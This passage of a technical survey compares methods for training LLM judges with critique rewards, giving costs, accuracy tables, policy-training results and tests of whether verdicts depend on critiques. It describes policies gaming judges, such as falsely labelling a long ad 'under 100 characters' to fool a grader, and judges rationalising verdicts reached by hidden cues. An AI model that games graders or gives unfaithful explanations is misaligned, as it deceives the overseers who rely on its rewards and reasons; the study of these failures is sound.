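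Some faults in the code or the critique never affect the reward. Tests may miss a security hole or an unusual input, and they don't measure readability. A critique that identifies one real bug and invents three others can still earn full credit if the reviser ignores the invented ones. For the person who froze during a presentation, there is no test of whether a reply is kinder. Even for code, an instruction that helps fix a bug isn't always a good reason to prefer one response, because the other may have the same bug.

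### What human critiques and grading cost

Suppose a developer wants reference critiques for 12,000 pairs, the number that Li and colleagues used. At 50 minutes each, the median time that OpenAI's contractors took to review code, one critique per pair would take

$$12{,}000 \times \frac{50}{60} = 10{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or about five years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is $400,000. This is an upper-end figure, since a short comment on two chat responses takes much less time than a code review. If people had already chosen the better response and needed only five more minutes to explain why, the total would fall to 1,000 hours. Having three people annotate each pair would triple either figure.

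Grading is far cheaper. If the judge writes eight critiques per pair and each check uses an assumed 3,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), one pass through the data uses

$$12{,}000 \times 8 \times 3{,}000 = 288 \text{ million tokens}.$$

The table applies the prices that Wang and colleagues list for their three graders.

| Grader | Listed price per million tokens | Cost of one pass |
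|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $15.00 | $4,320 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.00 | $576 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | $173 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these prices are for input or output tokens. Providers usually charge less for input, and most of a grader's tokens are input, so the real bill could be considerably lower. But the developer pays for grading again with every training run, and for the human critiques only once.

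It makes little sense to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on references and then choose the cheapest grader, when GPT-5 mini costs only about $400 more per pass than GPT-4o mini. A developer could also have GPT-5 mini grade everything and have Gemini regrade the least certain fifth, for about $1,440. An audit of 200 critiques would add about 67 hours of work if two people each spent ten minutes on every critique.

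Methods that check each critique many times need a cheaper grader. For each pair, EnGRICH applies three or four generated checklists to eight critiques. Pairs with a human critique also need eight checks against the human-based checklist, and a successful revision needs one more. Each pair therefore needs at most 33 checks, or nearly two million for all 60,000 pairs. At GPT-5 mini's listed price, these checks would cost almost $12,000 if each used 3,000 tokens. Li and colleagues avoid this cost by running the checks on the small model they also train as the judge, using a separate set of added weights.

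Grading also takes time. The figures below, from Wang and colleagues, are for one training step of RM-NLHF, including updates to its learned grader, MetaRM.

| Judge size | Verdict-only | Grading after writing | Grading during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 156 s | 289 s (+85%) | 196 s (+26%) |
| 32 billion parameters | 655 s | 874 s (+33%) | 766 s (+17%) |

Grading critiques while the judge is still writing others removes much of the delay. With the larger judge, writing and grading together take 381 seconds, compared with 376 for writing alone, so most of the remaining overhead comes from MetaRM. Over the 1,200 steps of the main experiments on 32 GPUs, the extra time is about 430 GPU-hours for the smaller judge and 1,200 for the larger one.

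Li and colleagues also timed EnGRICH's training and describe its overhead as comparable to that of RM-NLHF and RationaleRM. Their measurement excludes the time spent preparing the checklist models, including the time the larger model took to write the examples. None of these methods needs the grader after training, so running the finished judge takes about as much compute as running a verdict-only judge.

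Wang and colleagues suggest that larger judges could eventually compare their own critiques with the references, which would remove the need for outside models. But a judge that grades its own critiques might miss the same faults it missed when writing them, so its grades would need an especially careful audit.

The next table compares the main approaches. All of them except revision with tests also need preference labels.

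| Approach | Human labour | Grading calls | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading without a reference | None beyond the audit | One per critique | 27% to 73% of critiques, depending on the model |
| RationaleRM | A critique for every pair | One per critique | Unknown for individual critiques |
| RM-NLHF | Critiques for 22% of pairs | One per critique with a reference; MetaRM scores the rest | About 14% with GPT-5 mini, plausibly 7% to 27% |
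| R-Align | Human comments on HelpSteer3 only | One per critique, plus one reference per pair | F1 of 0.90 against people for Gemini 3 Pro; unknown for the training grader |
| EnGRICH | Critiques for 20% of pairs | Up to 33 short checks per pair | Not measured against people |
| DECERT | No critiques | At least one per critique, plus an issue list per pair | Misses 10.5% of invented evidence and about a third of omissions |
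| Revision with tests | No critiques, but someone must supply tests | At least one revision and test run per critique | Depends on the tests and the reviser |

The error rates are based on different samples and different definitions of a mistake, so we can't use them to rank the approaches. DECERT's figures, for instance, are based on flaws that researchers planted, which may be easier to detect than natural ones.

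For general conversation and writing, human critiques on part of the data and a mid-priced grader currently seem to be the best value. The RM-NLHF test suggests that a cheaper model with a reference can be at least as accurate as a much more expensive model without one. For code with good tests, revision can replace most of the human critiques, but a separate check for false claims is still worthwhile because the tests won't detect them.

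## Effects on verdict accuracy and on models trained with the judge

A developer who pays for reference critiques and a grader usually wants better verdicts, because the policy learns from the verdicts alone. The fairest test is to train the same model on the same data twice and change only the reward. Wang and colleagues ran this test for RationaleRM, and Lai and colleagues ran it for R-Align. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison for DECERT. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. For DECERT on JudgeBench, a pair counts as correct only if the judge gets it right with the two responses in either order.

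| Method and judge | Test | Verdict-only | With critique supervision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 | +3.1 |
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | +9.1 |
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 | +2.2 |
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 | +6.3 |
| DECERT, Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 | +3.7 |
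| DECERT, Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 39.1 | 42.6 | +3.5 |
| DECERT, Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 | +2.7 |
| DECERT, Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 48.3 | 52.0 | +3.7 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | +0.2 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 89.2 | 89.8 | +0.6 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-8B | PPE-Preference | 63.7 | 63.6 | −0.1 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 | +0.8 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | +3.9 |
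| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 | 0.0 |

RationaleRM's gains are the largest. Averaged over its two tests, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for the smaller judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger one. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, the smaller judge got 32 more right and the larger one 22 more. More than half of those extra pairs tested knowledge, where a judge has to check facts. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that a judge rewarded only for its verdict gives up laborious checking and relies on easier cues. The verdict rewards in training were almost equal, so the easier cues apparently worked on HelpSteer3 but failed on less familiar questions.

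However, the comparison doesn't include the untrained models' scores on these two tests, so it doesn't show whether the critique reward taught the judges something new or only prevented the verdict-only reward from damaging skills they already had. R-Align's results do show an improvement over the untrained model. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% on RewardBench 2 before training, about the same as the verdict-only judge, and 92.0% after training with R-Align.

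DECERT's gains are smaller but appear for both models on both tests. On JudgeBench, each judge got 12 or 13 more pairs right, which could be chance for either judge alone. The verdict-only version also had fewer pairs of outputs to train on, since it lacked the all-correct pairs. Sun and colleagues credit critique supervision with making the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-8B preferred the same response in both orders for 67.9% of pairs before training and 81.4% after. That comparison doesn't include a verdict-only judge, so ordinary training on labels might explain part of the gain.

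R-Align barely changed accuracy outside RewardBench 2. PPE-Preference leaves little room for improvement, because even Gemini 3 Pro often disagrees with its labels.

For RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3 alone, where every pair has a human critique. From about step 70 onward, the judges trained with the critique reward were more accurate on held-out pairs than the verdict-only judges. Rewarding critiques can therefore improve accuracy on HelpSteer3 too, at least for smaller judges.

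### A re-run that found no gain

While developing EnGRICH, Li and colleagues retrained two judges with several of these rewards, and RationaleRM's advantage disappeared. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests. The figures with one decimal place are averages of the published scores for three partial versions of EnGRICH.

| Training | Training pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
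| None | 0 | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Verdict-only reward | 60,000 | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RationaleRM's reward | 12,000 | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF's reward | 60,000 | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH, critique supervision on human-critiqued pairs only | 60,000 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH, checklist writer frozen | 60,000 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| EnGRICH, no guided revisions | 60,000 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.22 | 70.32 |

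Differences in the amount of training data confound the comparison between RationaleRM and the verdict-only reward. RationaleRM's reward could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the verdict-only judge trained on all 60,000 and made about five times as many updates. The judge trained with RationaleRM's reward still roughly matched the verdict-only judge. It may have learned more from each pair, or the verdict-only judge may have learned most of what it was going to learn by 12,000 pairs. Training a verdict-only judge on the same 12,000 pairs would distinguish these explanations, but the re-run doesn't include such a judge.

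The missing data probably isn't the whole explanation. With MetaRM, RM-NLHF's reward covered all 60,000 pairs, and it also did only about as well as the verdict-only reward. When Li and colleagues kept all the pairs but applied EnGRICH's critique supervision only to those with human critiques, Qwen3-4B gained about 1.3 points over the verdict-only judge and Gemma3-12B gained nothing. With tests of this size, a difference of less than about one point could easily be due to chance.

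The two experiments also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues let RationaleRM's judges write up to 12,000 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 and turned off Qwen3-4B's extended reasoning. A reward for finding real faults may help more when the judge can write more while looking for them. Li and colleagues also trained for one pass instead of two, and their seven tests don't include JudgeBench, where RationaleRM had gained most. On RM-Bench, which both teams used, the critique reward raised scores by two to three points in the original experiment and lowered them by 0.2 and 1.4 points in the re-run.

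So the re-run suggests that the benefit depends on the model and training set-up, but it doesn't refute the original result. Developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than those they compare it with, which could favour RationaleRM in one paper and EnGRICH in the other.

EnGRICH's own gain is easier to interpret because the version without guided revisions trains the judge on the same 60,000 pairs as the verdict-only baseline and adds only the checklist score to the reward. This version beat the baseline by 2.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.9 with Gemma3-12B. Guided revisions added about another point for each judge.

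Most of this gain depended on continuing to train the model that writes the checklists. When Li and colleagues froze that model after it had learned from the human critiques, the judges did only about as well as verdict-only judges. The continued training relies heavily on labels, so it may improve verdicts by finding claims that tend to accompany the right answer. So the higher accuracy is only weak evidence that human reasons improve verdicts.

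Sun and colleagues independently tested R-Align's released 8-billion-parameter judge, which scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench. Their own verdict-only judge, built on the same base model, scored 73.5% and 48.3%. They didn't test the verdict-only judge that Lai and colleagues had trained for comparison, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of R-Align's reward. The results suggest that data and training method can matter as much as the critique reward.

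It seems reasonable to expect a gain of two or three points on unfamiliar tests. The results range from a slight loss to a gain of nine points, but each figure appears to come from a single training run, so some of that spread is probably chance.

### Why equal accuracy can hide a difference

Critique supervision could improve the policy even if it left verdict accuracy unchanged. Accuracy tests use a fixed set of responses, but training shifts the policy's responses toward those the judge rewards.

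Suppose a judge has a habit of choosing whichever response contains a bulleted list. In the test set, this habit decides 20% of the pairs and gives the right verdict on 60% of them. The judge gets 80% of the other pairs right, so its accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.76.$$

Once the policy has learned to write lists everywhere, the habit might decide 90% of the comparisons and be right only half the time. Accuracy on the policy's new answers would then be

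$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.53.$$

Another judge might also score 76% on the test set but make its mistakes for unrelated reasons. The policy would have no single flaw to exploit, so that judge's accuracy should fall less.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose verdicts are about equally accurate, although RRM-32B's critiques are flawed much more often. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. The trained model's reward rose steadily in both runs, but its performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. The judges also differ in size and training, so the experiment doesn't establish that the critiques caused the difference.

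### Policies trained with R-Align

The comparison between R-Align and its verdict-only baseline is better controlled, because both judges start from the same model. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B and tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks. A program can check the answers on five of them: two mathematics competitions, GPQA (science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFBench (precise instructions). The other three test conversation and general tasks, and a language model scores the answers. The table gives averages for each group, calculated from the published scores.

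| Judge that trained the policy | Five checkable tests | Three model-scored tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict-only reward | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only reward | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
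| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

R-Align raised the overall average by 2.1 points with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger one. Training the smaller judge with the verdict-only reward made it slightly less useful for training policies than it was before.

All six policies scored lower on the checkable tests than the original policy. R-Align's policies lost less than the verdict-only ones, but training with the untrained Qwen3-8B judge lowered scores the least. The improvement over the original policy therefore comes entirely from the tests that a language model scores.

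R-Align also did worse on some individual tests. With the smaller judge, its policy scored 26.9 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 30.3 for the verdict-only policy and 32.0 before policy training. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, it scored 51.7, compared with 55.0 for the verdict-only policy. With the larger judge, R-Align tied on IFBench and gained four points on MultiChallenge. The 3.4-point gap on IFBench may be noise, since it amounts to about ten of the test's roughly 300 prompts. Still, a developer who cares about precise instructions should test for them separately.

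*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a test is circular if it uses the same family of judges that supplied the training reward. The survey recommends using an unrelated judge, human ratings or a measure that a program can verify. The problem can also arise indirectly in critique supervision. If the model that scores the final answers has similar preferences to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote R-Align's references, or to GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the judge, it will favour R-Align's policies even if people would not.

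Stronger models also give R-Align's judge information that the verdict-only judge doesn't receive. A reference critique from Gemini can point out an error that the judge would have missed, so some of the gain may come from a better teacher rather than from supervising critiques. Training another judge to imitate Gemini's critiques would help separate the two effects.

### Policies trained with RationaleRM and EnGRICH

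RationaleRM relies on human critiques for its references, so this concern applies to it less. Wang and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that had no instruction training, gave it a small amount of supervised training, and then trained it for 90 steps with either the verdict-only judge or the RationaleRM judge. They tested the resulting models on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer.

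| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Verdict-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| RationaleRM judge | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The reported confidence intervals for the two judges overlap on hard prompts, so the gain there may not be real. On creative writing they don't overlap, at roughly 60% to 64% for the verdict-only judge and 67% to 71% for RationaleRM. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, but the difference of about seven points is large.

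Creative writing improved most, which is surprising because RationaleRM barely improved the judge's agreement with human reasons on such tasks. But the verdict-only judge's agreement had fallen sharply, so the policy may have benefited mainly because the critique reward prevented that decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain constraints, such as required elements or a word limit, and that a judge trained only on verdicts is easier to fool about whether an answer meets them. In the "Tips" advertisements, for example, if a policy wrote "under 100 characters" above a longer text, o3-mini would accept it but o3 would not. A preference for longer stories could also contribute, and comparing the lengths of the two policies' answers would help rule this out.

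For EnGRICH, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with each of four Gemma3-12B judges. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge ran a tournament in which an answer dropped out after two losses. An answer's reward depended on its final rank $\rho$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\rho - 1}{7}.$$

The winner therefore earned 1, the third-placed answer about 0.71 and the last 0. The policies were then tested on three benchmarks.

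| Judge that trained the policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Verdict-only reward | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RationaleRM's reward | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF's reward | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

IFEval is the most informative of these because a program checks whether each answer follows explicit instructions, such as a required format. EnGRICH's judge was the only one that improved the policy on IFEval. That policy beat the one trained with the verdict-only judge by 18 of 541 prompts, which is suggestive for a single run but not conclusive. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the gain on that benchmark.

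RationaleRM's reward again did no better than the verdict-only reward, even on creative writing, where it had gained seven points in the original experiment. The same difference in training data applies, since this judge learned from only 12,000 pairs.

### Do critique scores predict policy quality?

A developer would like to know which judge will train the best policy without running the policy training each time. Lai and colleagues propose choosing judges by the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the critique also passes their check. They call this the Fidelity Score:

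$$\text{Fidelity Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness}).$$

They report that the Fidelity Score predicts the average performance of the resulting policies much better than accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the correlation is 0.95 for the Fidelity Score and 0.37 for accuracy. Results on the other two test sets are similar.

These correlations apparently rest on only seven judges. The paper lists policy results for the untrained, verdict-only and R-Align versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the analysis also includes an RRM judge. Without RRM, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is about 0.90 for the Fidelity Score and 0.81 for accuracy. Most of the reported contrast between the two measures therefore seems to come from RRM, which has ordinary accuracy but produces poor critiques, and the policy trained with it collapsed.

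Six points are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.81. The usual 95% confidence interval would be about 0.3 to 0.99 for the first and about 0 to 0.98 for the second. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the six judges were independent, when they are versions of only two models.

The judge's ability could also produce the correlation. A more capable judge tends to write better critiques and choose better answers, so both the Fidelity Score and the policy would improve even if the critiques had no effect on the policy. For example, the two verdict-only judges have almost the same Fidelity Score on HelpSteer3 (40.4% for the smaller judge and 40.1% for the larger), but the policy trained with the larger one scored 1.8 points higher.

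Comparing judges of the same size removes much of this problem but leaves only three judges in each group. In both groups, R-Align has the highest Fidelity Score and trained the best policy, but of the other two judges, the one with the lower score trained the slightly better policy.

Li and colleagues' policy experiment provides a partial independent check, though they didn't design it as one. Their four judges rank in the same order by average verdict accuracy as the policies trained with them do on AlpacaEval 2. On the other two tests, the policy trained with the most accurate judge also did best, and the one trained with the least accurate judge did worst. Accuracy may therefore be a more useful guide than Lai and colleagues' figures suggest, although four judges are too few to establish that either.

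The best evidence for Lai and colleagues' claim comes from their smaller judge. R-Align barely changed this judge's accuracy but clearly improved its critiques, and the average score of the policy trained with it rose by 2.1 points. Model size and accuracy can't explain much of that gain, though chance variation in a single training run could. A stronger test would compare judges from different developers that have similar accuracy but critiques of different quality, and train several policies with each judge.

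## Testing whether the verdict depends on the critique

A judge can write a true and relevant critique that has no influence on its verdict, in which case better critiques won't change which of the policy's answers earn a reward. The responses can reach the verdict by two routes:

$$\text{responses} \rightarrow \text{critique} \rightarrow \text{verdict}$$

$$\text{responses} \rightarrow \text{verdict}$$

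An ordinary judge can reach its verdict through its critique or directly from the responses, because the responses are still in its context when it gives the verdict. In the example of the user who froze during a presentation, the judge writes that response A is empathetic and B is clinical, then chooses A. It may choose A because of what it wrote, or because A has a bulleted list, in which case it would have chosen A after almost any critique. A reader would see the same critique and verdict either way.

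Suppose one judge's verdict is a function $f(r)$ of its critique and another's is a function $g(x)$ of the responses. If $f(r) = g(x)$ for every critique they actually write, their outputs are identical, so a grader that computes reward from the text and verdict also gives them the same reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that reward models in general can't distinguish genuine reasoning from rationalisation after the fact when they have only the generated text. DECERT's decision-support score requires the critique to support the verdict, which rules out open contradictions like those Wang and colleagues saw when they rewarded only critiques. But a judge can also meet this requirement by choosing a verdict first and then writing a critique to justify it.

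### Why a good critique might still decide the verdict

There is still reason to expect critique rewards to make the verdict depend on the critique. To report that a response divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, a judge has to do the calculation or something close to it. If it can't do that before it starts writing, it has to work the problem out in the text, and the error it finds is then an obvious basis for the verdict. Rewarding accurate critiques would therefore also train the reasoning that determines the verdict.

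Experiments on reasoning models partly support this. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks and rewarded only its final answers. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 of the tasks, but it reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where the reasoning had little influence after training, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning apparently influenced the answer when the model needed it to do the task.

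Verdicts may depend less on the critique when the judge is strong enough to work out the answer without writing anything down. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict with no explanation. On the harder comparisons, Qwen3-30B's consistency got 52% worse, but DeepSeek-V3's stayed stable or improved.

Better verdicts after critique training don't show that the verdict depends on the critique. The same weights produce both, so learning to find faults could also improve the verdicts a judge reaches without using its critique.

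Many judges also reason at length before they write the critique, and the reward may not cover that reasoning. RationaleRM's reward, for example, covers only the list of reasons and the verdict. The judge could reach its verdict in the earlier reasoning and then add the list as a summary. That summary might be accurate even though replacing it would not change the verdict. But since graders usually ignore the earlier reasoning, the reward doesn't ensure that the summary matches it. Anyone testing such a judge should run the tests both with and without the earlier reasoning in its context.

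### Four tests

| Test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Edit a response so that a decisive fact changes | Whether the critique and the verdict respond to the evidence |
| Replace or reverse the critique, then sample the verdict again | Whether the verdict responds to the critique |
| Hide the responses and decide from the critique alone | Whether the critique contains enough to reach the verdict |
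| Predict the verdict before the judge writes the critique | Whether the direct route already leads to the same verdict |

Only the second test directly measures how much the critique influences the verdict. The others are still useful, partly because they help explain that test's result.

### Editing a response

If a tester corrects the conversion error in response B's answer to the question about light's travel time, a judge whose critique depends on the responses should stop reporting it.

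Sun and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,000 pairs. They minimally edited one response in each pair to change an important issue, then measured how many critiques contained an updated assessment of that issue and how many still contained a claim that the edit had made false.

| Base model | Critiques that updated: comparison judge | Critiques that updated: DECERT | Stale claims: comparison judge | Stale claims: DECERT |
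|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 88.9% | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 93.4% | 30.5% | 7.3% |

The paper's text doesn't specify whether the comparison judge was untrained or trained on verdicts alone, so training on verdicts might explain some of the improvement.

The two rates for the Qwen comparison judge add up to 117.7%. If they cover the same pairs, the judge both updated its assessment and repeated the outdated claim in at least 17.7% of its critiques. With DECERT, the sum is 100.7%. Most of Qwen's improvement therefore seems to come from removing these contradictions, since the judge already detected most of the edits.

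This is good evidence that DECERT's critiques depend on the responses, but it isn't evidence that the verdicts depend on the critiques, because neither rate involves the verdict. A judge could choose by the direct route, go back to the responses to write its critique, and still score well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish whether the critiques reflect the model's actual decision process.

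Measuring the verdict as well would be of limited help. *JPO* (2026), which covers models that predict criminal judgments, reports a test on 500 cases with edited facts. The trained model's cited article, charge or sentence changed as the law required in 83% of cases, compared with 61% for a model trained only by imitation and 43% for the original model. The paper treats this as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction. But the model also reads the edited facts directly, so its prediction could change even if the reasoning had no effect on it.

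Editing the particular facts that a model gave as its reasons is more informative. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this with models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the stated reasons no longer held. GPT-4.1 reversed its decision in 65.0% of the valid cases, GPT-5 in 59.5%, and an existing matching system in 48.9%. In the remaining valid cases, the model still rejected the patient even though none of its stated reasons applied. Those reasons may still have had some influence, since the model may have had others that it didn't list, but its explanation was incomplete at best.

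The same test would work for judges. If a judge rejects the risotto for its chicken stock and its 45 minutes of simmering, the tester can change both and see whether the judge still prefers the curry. The tester also needs edits that shouldn't change the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compares edits that change a claim's meaning, such as replacing "some" with "all", with a control that changes only the formatting. A judge that changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit is probably reacting to something other than the facts.

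### Replacing the critique

For the second test, the tester keeps the prompt and responses, replaces the judge's critique with one that argues for the other response, and samples a new verdict. The new critique shouldn't name a winner. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge that reasons in text has already committed to an answer before it reaches the verdict, and the verdict only restates that answer. If the inserted critique ends with "so B is better", the test may measure only whether the judge can copy that conclusion.

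Suppose a tester reverses 100 critiques from each of two judges, and the verdict follows the reversed critique 35 times for the first judge and 80 times for the second. The second judge seems to depend much more on its critiques, but inserted text can read oddly, and odd text might change a verdict regardless of what it argues. As a control, the tester can insert critiques that are equally awkward but argue for the original choice.

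| Verdicts that change, out of 100 | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed critique | 35 | 80 |
| Odd critique, same argument as the original | 15 | 15 |
| Difference | 20 | 65 |

With samples this size, the true difference could plausibly be from 8 to 32 for the first judge and from about 55 to 75 for the second. If the control had changed 33 of the first judge's verdicts, the test would have given almost no evidence that the critique's argument mattered.

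The test can also miss dependence if the judge ignores edited text because it is unfamiliar. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in a model's reasoning to see whether its later behaviour changed. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect, and the model often ignored them. Alternatives sampled from the model itself had much larger effects. The first judge may therefore have kept some of its 65 unchanged verdicts because it ignored unfamiliar text.

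The judge's own samples avoid this problem. If the judge writes eight critiques of the same pair and reaches different verdicts, it has already supplied natural arguments for both sides, and the tester can learn from them without editing. Since the prompt and responses are fixed, the verdicts can differ only because of the text the judge has written so far or chance in sampling the verdict. The tester can check for chance by resampling the verdict several times after each critique. If each critique keeps leading to its own verdict, something in the text must be responsible, though it might be a stray phrase such as "A feels stronger" rather than the faults the critique describes. These pairs also tend to be close calls, and the judge may rely less on its critique when the choice is easy.

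A low score on this test can come from a careful judge, since many reversed critiques will be false and the judge may reject them after rereading the responses. The judge that follows 80 of 100 could be accepting critiques without checking them. One remedy is to use reversed critiques that contain only true statements, such as a list of the better response's real but minor faults.

Another is to change the responses and the critique separately. Let $x$ be the original responses and $x'$ an edited version in which the other response deserves to win. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the critiques that the judge writes for each version. If the judge chooses A with probability $P(A \mid x, r)$, then

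$$\text{effect through the critique} = P(A \mid x, r) - P(A \mid x, r'),$$

$$\text{direct effect} = P(A \mid x, r) - P(A \mid x', r).$$

Suppose a judge chooses A 95% of the time with the original responses and critique, 60% when only the critique changes, and 30% when only the responses change. The effect through the critique is 35 percentage points and the direct effect of the responses is 65, so the judge relies on both, but more on the responses. A judge that ignores false critiques only because it has checked them would also show a large direct effect, so the tester still needs to look at how the judge handles true critiques.

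Related tests on other kinds of model give mixed results. *RFEval* (2026) tests reasoning models by altering their reasoning. Most failures were inconsistencies between positions a model took in its output, and fewer were cases where the altered reasoning had no influence. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful and that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures the influence of reasoning by altering a model's internal activations while it processes the reasoning text. Plausible reasoning sometimes had almost no influence on the answer, but models tuned for reasoning generally depended on their reasoning more than larger models without such tuning.

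### Hiding the responses

In the third test, another model or a person reads the critique without seeing the responses or the verdict, then picks a winner or answers "can't tell". Allowing "can't tell" keeps lucky guesses on uninformative critiques from inflating the result.

Yu and colleagues use a version of this test for reasoning models. They remove the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then have a second model answer twice, once with the question and reasoning and once with the reasoning alone. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match. After training that rewarded only final answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. In one example, the model got better at manipulating matrices while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

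A simpler alternative is to show a model both the critique and the verdict and ask whether they agree. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) does this with GPT-4o, which labels each explanation as consistent with the verdict, contradictory or unclear, without assessing the code. However, a model that sees the verdict may interpret a vague critique as supporting it, so hiding the verdict seems safer.

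Passing this test doesn't show that the judge used the critique, or even that the critique is good. For example, o3-mini's critique of the "Tips" advertisements praised response B's emoji and its heading about length. A reader who saw only that critique would easily pick B, the correct response.

### Predicting the verdict before the critique

For the fourth test, the tester asks the judge for an immediate verdict and compares it with the one that it gives after writing a critique. Yu and colleagues measure this more finely by cutting off the reasoning at every point and making the model answer. If $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after all of them, the causal importance of the reasoning is

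$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A score near 0 means that the model was about as likely to give its final answer at every cut as at the end. After training, the score was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks.

Critiques can be useful even when a judge's immediate and final verdicts usually agree. Suppose the two verdicts match on 85 of 100 pairs. Of the 15 that change, 11 go from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Writing the critique then raises accuracy by seven percentage points.

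The critique may still influence the other 85, even if the decision comes early. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examines a fact-checking model that fills in its whole output gradually instead of writing from left to right. The model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, yet the verdict still depended strongly on the quality of the justification. When researchers fixed an incorrect verdict in advance and let the model write the justification, 44% of the justifications contradicted that verdict and supported the correct answer.

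A tester could also train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the verdict from the judge's activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) shows why this needs careful interpretation. On a benchmark where the more attractive answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on their activations reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The activations contained information about the better answer that the verdicts didn't reflect.

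Mukherjee and Sitaram also altered the activations of 41 judges while they ran, and could reverse verdicts starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network. They distinguish between information that a probe can detect, components that influence the verdict, and information that the judge actually used to decide. Their experiments establish the first two but not the third. A probe that predicts the verdict before the critique is written shows that the information is available early. The tester still has to replace the critique to find out whether the verdict depends on it.

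### What studies of judges have found

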